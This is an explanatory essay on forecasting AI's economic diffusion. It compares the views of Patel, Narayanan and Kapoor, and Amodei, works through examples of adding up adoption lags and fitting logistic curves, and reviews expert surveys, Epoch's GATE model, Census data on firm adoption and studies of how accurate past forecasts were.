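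Regulators can also loosen supervision after a set number of cases instead of a set period of time. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. At ten patients a day, the AI would reach the lightest supervision in 50 days. But it can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Each riskier drug and each additional state may require a new decision by people who have not seen Utah's results or do not trust them.

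Safety data won't settle every decision about whether to allow a use of AI. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on legal advice from AI, and resistance to self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. These restrictions protect existing jobs and habits as well as the public, and a more capable model might increase the opposition.

Habits can slow adoption even where no one's permission is needed. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, writes that it would have been easy not to think about AI during a few weeks away. Family life, food and transport had hardly changed, and Lambert thinks the whole transformation could take a century. Frequent new models can also slow adoption. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4, some users missed its personality, which Narayanan, quoted by O'Reilly, called "a whole new switching cost".

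### Patel's change of mind

Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) gives progress in mathematics as a major reason. Models went from failing at school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years, and he thinks AI research resembles the well-defined problems that models are best at. A company that trains models mostly wants a method that measurably works, and needs a new theory less than a mathematician does.

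In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still thinks that AI's usefulness is limited, and that firms still employ people, because AI lacks certain learning abilities. He remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He now expects AI to acquire those abilities much sooner, through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes AI better. If firms are waiting only for better models, as he argued in February, the economic effects should come much sooner too.

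Narayanan and Kapoor interpret the same developments differently. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* argues that programming has very few regulatory barriers and yet has had no mass layoffs, so most other professions should be even better protected. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. In a note on that estimate, Narayanan says that many companies already have AI write nearly all their code but ship software only moderately faster. He expects that even if AI fully automates individual tasks, people will still do the work between them, which is essential but hard to specify. Patel might respond that AI still lacks the ability to do that work.

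The strongest evidence for Patel comes from METR, whose staff spent three months inside Anthropic. He reports that METR concluded the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. That is much more than the 15 to 20% Amodei guessed in February, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Kapoor and colleagues published three days before Patel's essay, so they address the general argument rather than his version of it. They argue that AI is improving faster on checkable tasks than on open-ended ones. When they had agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

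Narayanan and Kapoor have also changed their view a little. In September 2025 they expected their framework to hold even if AI began to improve itself, though with less confidence. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as self-improvement. But he said that no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. So even if Patel's forecast for 2030 comes true, the two sides would still disagree about what happens afterwards in hospitals and insurance companies.

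### What would count against each view

The table gives one possible test for each position. The dates and thresholds are illustrative, except for Amodei's five years.

| Position | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The largest effects take decades (Narayanan and Kapoor) | By 2035, AI has added 2 percentage points a year to national productivity growth for several years, or a heavily regulated industry has reorganised most of its work around AI |
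| Much faster than before, but not instant (Amodei) | Five years after AI can do nearly any job done at a computer, it still earns far less than trillions of dollars a year |
| Missing abilities explain most of the delay (Patel) | AI matches people at a whole job in blind comparisons and costs less, no law forbids its use, and firms go on hiring people for that job for years |

Amodei's prediction could go untested indefinitely, because the five years start only when the abilities exist, and people can dispute whether they do. Agreeing on a measure beforehand would help, such as a 90% success rate on new freelance projects that no developer has seen. Narayanan and Kapoor's view will take the longest to test, but their claim about programming can be checked sooner. They predict a human bottleneck in programming, the profession with the fewest outside obstacles. That prediction would be wrong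 if companies where AI does nearly all the engineers' tasks began to deliver several times as much useful software per person.

Patel's view is the easiest to test early, in occupations where customers buy finished work from strangers. Clients of translators, illustrators and video editors can often switch to AI without waiting for an employer to rewrite its procedures. If AI matched these workers' standard and clients still took ten years to switch, the delay would have to come from habit and trust.

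## Forecasting when the effects will be broadly felt

Disagreements about how fast AI will spread are mostly about how long particular steps take, so a forecast is easier to check if it estimates each step separately. The forecaster starts with the date when AI can do a task well enough, then adds the time it takes for a suitable product to go on sale, for people to adopt it and for them to reorganise their work around it.

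### Adding up the lags

Suppose someone wants to forecast when half of a country's hospitals will let AI write discharge letters that no doctor checks. The table gives invented estimates in years, with ranges that should each contain the true value four times out of five.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models become reliable enough | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| An approved product goes on sale | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
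| The typical hospital buys it | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| That hospital changes its checks, records and rules on liability | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 4 | 10.5 | 17 |

The total range of 4 to 17 years is too wide, because reaching either end would require all four steps to be fast or all four to be slow. If the steps are independent and the errors follow bell curves, the margins combine as √(1² + 0.5² + 2² + 3²), or 3.8 years. That puts the forecast at 10.5 years, with a range of roughly 7 to 14. But a single cause, such as opposition from doctors, could slow several steps at once. The more the steps' durations rise and fall together, the closer the range gets to 4 to 17.

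Knowing exactly when the models will be good enough would reduce the margin only from 3.8 years to 3.6, while halving the uncertainty about reorganisation would reduce it to 2.7. For this forecast, a study of how hospitals have changed their procedures would be more useful than a better estimate of when models will improve.

Adding up the time each step takes also assumes that no step starts until the previous one ends. In practice, a hospital can settle who is liable before the product exists, which shortens the total. But a step can take decades and can't take less than zero time, so realistic ranges usually extend further toward later dates.

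### Amodei's forecast and the cost of being early

In February 2026, Amodei gave Patel a forecast with only two steps. He said his "country of geniuses" was one to two years away, or perhaps three, and that trillions of dollars in revenue would follow one to five years later. If the first step takes one to two years, the revenue would arrive between early 2028 and early 2033.

Amodei nevertheless found it hard to see how the industry's revenue could fail to reach the trillions before 2030. In the slowest case he considered plausible, the models arrive in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue takes two more years to reach the trillions. That case leaves out the five-year lag he had just allowed for. He said he was sceptical of a lag that long, but it would make the latest date three years later, so much of his confidence about 2030 depends on dismissing it.

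Buying computing capacity ahead of that revenue is especially risky because the commitments last for years. Buying $1 trillion of computing a year for five years means committing to spend $5 trillion. Anthropic started 2026 with about $10 billion in annualised revenue, meaning a year's revenue at the current rate. If that grew tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. If it grew fivefold a year, it would reach only $250 billion, and a company that had bought $1 trillion of computing a year would go bankrupt. The same would happen if tenfold growth came a year late.

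A company that buys too little computing loses customers but survives, so it makes sense for Anthropic to buy less than Amodei's best guess would justify. The amount it buys is therefore a poor guide to when he expects the revenue. The industry as a whole looks less cautious. By his rough figures, it will be building about 300 gigawatts of computing in 2029, at $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, or $3–4.5 trillion a year in total. If the revenue took five years to follow the models, someone would have to cover much of that cost without it.

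Caution has probably cost Anthropic sales so far. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Amodei guessed that growth would slow in 2026, but by September the company was earning around $65 billion a year, more than the about $50 billion that tenfold growth would have brought by then. In June it had too little computing capacity to keep its best model in ordinary subscriptions.

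Even trillions of dollars in AI revenue might not mean that AI's effects are broadly felt. Two trillion dollars is about 2% of the world's output, and a few industries could account for most of that revenue.

### Why early figures do not show the ceiling

Logistic curves that start out almost identically can later diverge widely, so fitting one to the figures so far is an unreliable way to estimate the adoption step. The table compares two curves that both start at 5%, one with a ceiling of 90% and a speed of 0.40, the other with a ceiling of 30% and a speed of 0.489.

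| Year | Ceiling of 90% | Ceiling of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| 4 | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| 5 | 27.3% | 20.9% |
| 8 | 53.2% | 27.3% |

A survey with a margin of error of one percentage point could not distinguish these curves for the first three years. By year eight, the technology with the lower ceiling has almost finished spreading, while the one with the higher ceiling has reached just over half of its possible users. The difference first shows in the yearly gains. With the lower ceiling, they stop growing in about year four, after the curve has passed its midpoint. With the higher ceiling, they are still growing in year seven.

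The Census Bureau's figures for American firms, 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026, have the same problem. A logistic curve can pass through both points with any ceiling above 24.6%.

| Assumed ceiling | October 2027 | October 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | 30% |
| 50% | 33% | 47% |
| 90% | 35% | 67% |

Another year of data could make a ceiling of 30% look unlikely, but it would hardly help to distinguish a ceiling of 50% from one of 90%. The three curves also have fixed ceilings, whereas better or cheaper models could raise the real one. Forecasters therefore have to estimate the ceiling from evidence other than the curve, such as how many firms have work that AI could do at a price they would pay.

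### What experts expected at the start of 2026

In a 2026 survey, Karger and colleagues asked separately what AI will be able to do and how that will affect the American economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample included 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

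Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. The scenarios describe only capability, and an ability counts only if AI can match a person's cost and reliability. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

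The table gives the median forecasts of annual growth in American GDP. "AI experts" combines the company staff with the policy researchers.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029 if progress is rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

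Most official and private forecasts put growth in the late 2020s near 2%, so 2.5% is slightly optimistic, though close to recent growth. Economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion as the reason such capable AI would change so little, and many compared AI with electricity, cars or personal computers. They also mentioned shortages of power and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

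Diffusion explains the figures up to 2029 well, because most of them cover years before the AI in the rapid scenario would exist. It explains the figures for the late 2040s less well, because that AI would have existed for at least 15 years. Economists who still expect growth of only 3.5% by then must think either that the lags will be nearly as long as electricity's or that something else, such as bottleneck tasks, will limit the effects. Still, an extra percentage point of growth compounds, and in these forecasts rapid progress makes the economy 25% larger in 2050.

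Economists expected bigger changes in employment. The share of adults who have a job or are looking for one was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The median economist expected it to fall to 58.3% by 2050, or to 59.2% if AI progress is slow and 55% if it is rapid. Rapid rather than slow progress therefore accounts for about four points of the decline, or roughly 10 million people. Yet the unemployment rate in the rapid scenario would be only 6%, because people who have stopped looking for work don't count as unemployed. Forecasters who look for AI's effects only in the unemployment rate could therefore miss them.

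### What the experts disagreed about

Karger and colleagues also identified the sources of the spread in economists' forecasts of growth up to 2029 by dividing the variance (a standard measure of spread) into four parts.

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
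| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Each economist was very unsure, and this accounts for most of the spread in their forecasts. Disagreement between them accounts for 16.4%, and nearly all of it concerns what AI of a given capability would do to the economy rather than how capable AI would become.

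This contradicts Cunningham's conclusion, from a 2025 review of published forecasts, that people disagreed about the AI and not about the economics. Cunningham's table, *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), covers a much wider range of views than the survey. It lists a gain of 0.25–0.6% from a paper for the OECD and one of 30% from a paper by Epoch AI.

The 0.3% is small partly because the economists thought the scenario made little difference to growth. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 10% chance and another gives it 30%. Their growth forecasts would differ by 0.2 percentage points if both think rapid progress would add one point to growth, and by 4 points if both think it would add 20. Disagreement about capability therefore affects forecasts much more among people who expect explosive growth, and the survey included few of them.

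Some of the 16.1% could also reflect disagreement about capability, since economists may have imagined different AI systems when they read the description of rapid progress. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because most respondents who departed from the description did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking than in robotics. The sample is a greater concern, because its 121 experts are about 2.5% of the 4,866 invited. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have drawn answers towards them.

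In February 2026, a related panel of forecasters thought rapid AI progress was more likely than this survey's respondents did, but made almost the same economic forecasts. This supports the main finding, because people could become more optimistic about AI without changing their minds about the economy.

### A model that derives growth from automation

Epoch AI's *GATE* calculates economic growth from assumptions about automation instead of asking people for forecasts. Epoch AI describes the model's core as a feedback loop in which investment buys computing power, which is used to produce more capable AI, and that AI gradually automates the tasks people do now. Output rises, and some of it pays for further investment. The model includes adjustment costs, which make very fast change expensive.

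In the model's default scenario, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, according to *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* says that more than a fifth of the world's yearly output is reinvested in AI in this scenario. If that investment produced all the growth, each dollar invested would have to raise yearly output by about a dollar within a year.

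Such a return isn't absurd if AI can eventually do every job. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and much of that would go to AI under full automation. An investment of $25 trillion, the optimal amount for 2025 in the model, could then pay for itself in well under two years. But if some essential tasks always need a person, much of that return disappears.

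The world did not invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025. That sum is 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI's Stargate project announced, and about 30 times the annual rate of US spending on data centres and their equipment in 2026. With a month to go before 2027, there is no sign of 23% growth. The lack of such growth doesn't refute the feedback loop, because the investment it depends on never happened. But the model's dates are a poor guide to the real economy, because investors did not invest the amount it calculates to be optimal. They may have doubted full automation, been unable to get the chips or not expected to keep the profits.

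GATE and the survey could be more useful together than their headline results suggest. GATE can estimate how much growth would follow if AI automated a given share of work, while the economists' doubts are mostly about how soon firms would let AI do that work.

### How well firms predicted their own use of AI

The Census Bureau asks firms whether they expect to use AI in six months, so their predictions can be compared with what happened. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, makes this comparison for 2023 to 2026. AI use at first grew more slowly than firms expected, then briefly faster, and recently at about the expected rate. The period of faster growth may partly reflect the change in the survey's wording in November 2025.

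In late 2025, more than 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and TechInformed reports that just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Similarly, about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and roughly that share were using it by the end of June, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). Goldschlag, who looked at the same survey, also concluded that firms' expectations track later use well.

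Firms' predictions of AI use were on average within 2 percentage points of actual use, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, though accuracy varied greatly between industries. Measuring the error in percentage points makes the early forecasts look more accurate than they were in relative terms. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. If the share had started at 4%, firms would have expected it to reach just over 5%, and it would have reached about 4.6%. The forecast would have been off by only half a point, but expected growth would have been almost twice actual growth.

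Firms' plans can also predict total adoption accurately even when many individual firms don't follow them. If 50 firms in a thousand plan to adopt AI and don't, while another 50 adopt it without having planned to, the predicted total is still right. Firms' plans are therefore good evidence about the next six months of adoption across the country, but weaker evidence about any one firm or industry. In late 2025, for example, firms in finance and professional services still underestimated how much their use of AI would grow.

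Firms predicted their use of AI better than its results. Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons early adopters gave for using AI in 2016–2018 with what later happened in their industries. In industries where firms had wanted to expand their range of products, productivity later grew somewhat faster. Where they had wanted to automate work, labour's contribution to growth did not fall detectably. The data cover whole industries, and most firms in them did not use AI, so a real effect could easily go undetected.

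### Forecasts of capability and revenue

Two reviews have compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers forecasts by 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected very powerful AI soon. Todd's review from October 2026 covers forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, the public, company leaders and Todd. The table shows some of the results. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and OSWorld tests simple tasks on a computer.

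| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% (the 421) | 40.7% |
| OSWorld score, end of 2025 | 60% (the 421) | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (the 421) | $30.4 billion |
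| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | 2% (the 421) | 0.6% |

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI, especially superforecasters and the public. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but their predictions for the next six months would have done well as predictions for the next six to 18 months. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress, projected that the largest AI company would earn only $38 billion a year by September 2026, well below Anthropic's actual $65 billion.

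Todd's "almost everyone" has exceptions. The 421 forecasters were nearly exact on FrontierMath and overestimated progress on a programming test, expecting 88% when the best score was 81%. Todd chose which forecasts to revisit and graded some personally, so the review is less systematic than a contest with a fixed list of questions. But Todd also admits to making wrong forecasts, which makes the general conclusion more credible.

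One of Todd's mistakes was to expect test scores to rise by a steady number of points. Near the bottom of an S-shaped curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd also assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow part of the way back to its earlier pace, but it did not.

Revenue may be the most informative line in the table, because customers pay for what they expect to use. The 421 forecasters were more bullish about AI than almost anyone, yet revenue was nearly double what they predicted. Part of the reason is that the survey used an outdated figure of $4.7 billion for revenue at the end of 2024, when it was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

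### Whether capability really outran its effects

Among the wider effects in the table, only public concern fell short of the forecasts. AI use at work grew faster than most forecasters expected. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there were none. The record therefore doesn't quite support the conclusion that AI itself beat the forecasts while its wider effects fell short.

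"No large effect yet" is also a much easier forecast than a test score, because it would have been right whether AI had added nothing to productivity or half a percentage point. A forecaster who predicted 40% on FrontierMath could have been wrong by 20 points in either direction, and the error would have been clear the week the score came out.

Forecasts of AI revenue could be badly wrong while forecasts of GDP stayed roughly right, because the revenue was small relative to the economy. Revenue grew fivefold in 2025, but the 421 forecasters' error at the end of that year was about $14 billion, or 0.04% of the American economy. Even the $100 billion revenue figure for mid-2026 was only 0.3% of the economy, and part of it came from customers abroad. If each dollar of spending had produced three dollars of value, the total would still have been hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in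 growth.

Timing makes the comparison even less fair. Test scores appear within days of a model's release, but a firm that bought the same model in June 2026 may not finish reorganising until 2028. The effects visible in 2026 come mostly from older models, so it would be fairer to compare them with forecasts about those models.

Many people who expected slow progress in AI also expected small effects in the 2020s. Progress was much faster than they expected, but the effects were still small. Either new capabilities take longer to have effects than they assumed, or high test scores translated into less usefulness at work. The forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected will be better evidence, because they state what each person expects if progress is slow, moderate or rapid. In 2030, a forecaster who misjudged the pace of progress can still get credit for correctly predicting the effects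 of the progress that occurred.

### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

A forecast that AI's effects will be "broadly felt by 2032" is hard to prove wrong unless it includes a measurable quantity. For example, a forecaster could predict that by 2032 the Harvard survey will show Americans using generative AI in a fifth of their working hours, or that fewer than 60% of American adults will have a job or be looking for one.

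A forecast of a named quantity can also be checked early. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study expected people to use generative AI in 10.1% of working hours in 2030, or 24.2% if progress is rapid. In the Harvard survey, the share was 5.3% in August 2026. If it grew at a steady proportional rate from there, it would reach about 7% in August 2028 on the path to 10.1% and 11% on the path to 24.2%, a difference that a survey should be able to detect. But 5.3% is slightly below the 5.7% that Todd reports for the end of 2025. If both figures measure the same thing, the share hardly grew in the first eight months of 2026, even though the models improved greatly and revenue rose sharply.

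The effects of AI can be seen among the people and firms who use it most before they appear in any average. These users are a biased sample, because they adopt early where AI suits their work best, so their results are better evidence of what is possible than of what will be typical. The delay before everyone else follows is more useful for forecasting. Suppose the leading tenth of law firms let AI draft routine contracts in 2026 and the typical firm does the same in 2029. If the leaders then let AI handle negotiations in 2028 and the typical firm follows in 2029, the delay has fallen from three years to one, and forecasts for the next use of AI should assume a shorter delay. If the typical firm never follows, the leaders' work was probably unusual.

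Economic averages that show little effect from AI so far are weak evidence about its later effects. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI's effects on the economy are equally likely to be large by 2035 or to stay small. If they are going to be large, there is perhaps a 90% chance that the 2026 figures look ordinary, because most of the reorganisation lies ahead. If they are going to stay small, the chance is 99%. Ordinary figures in 2026 should therefore lower the forecaster's confidence in large effects only from 50% to 48%.

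Another year of ordinary figures would be much stronger evidence in 2033. By then, large effects due within two years should already be visible, so the chance of ordinary figures might be 30% on the first view and 95% on the second. Seeing them would lower the forecaster's confidence in the first view from 48% to about 22%.
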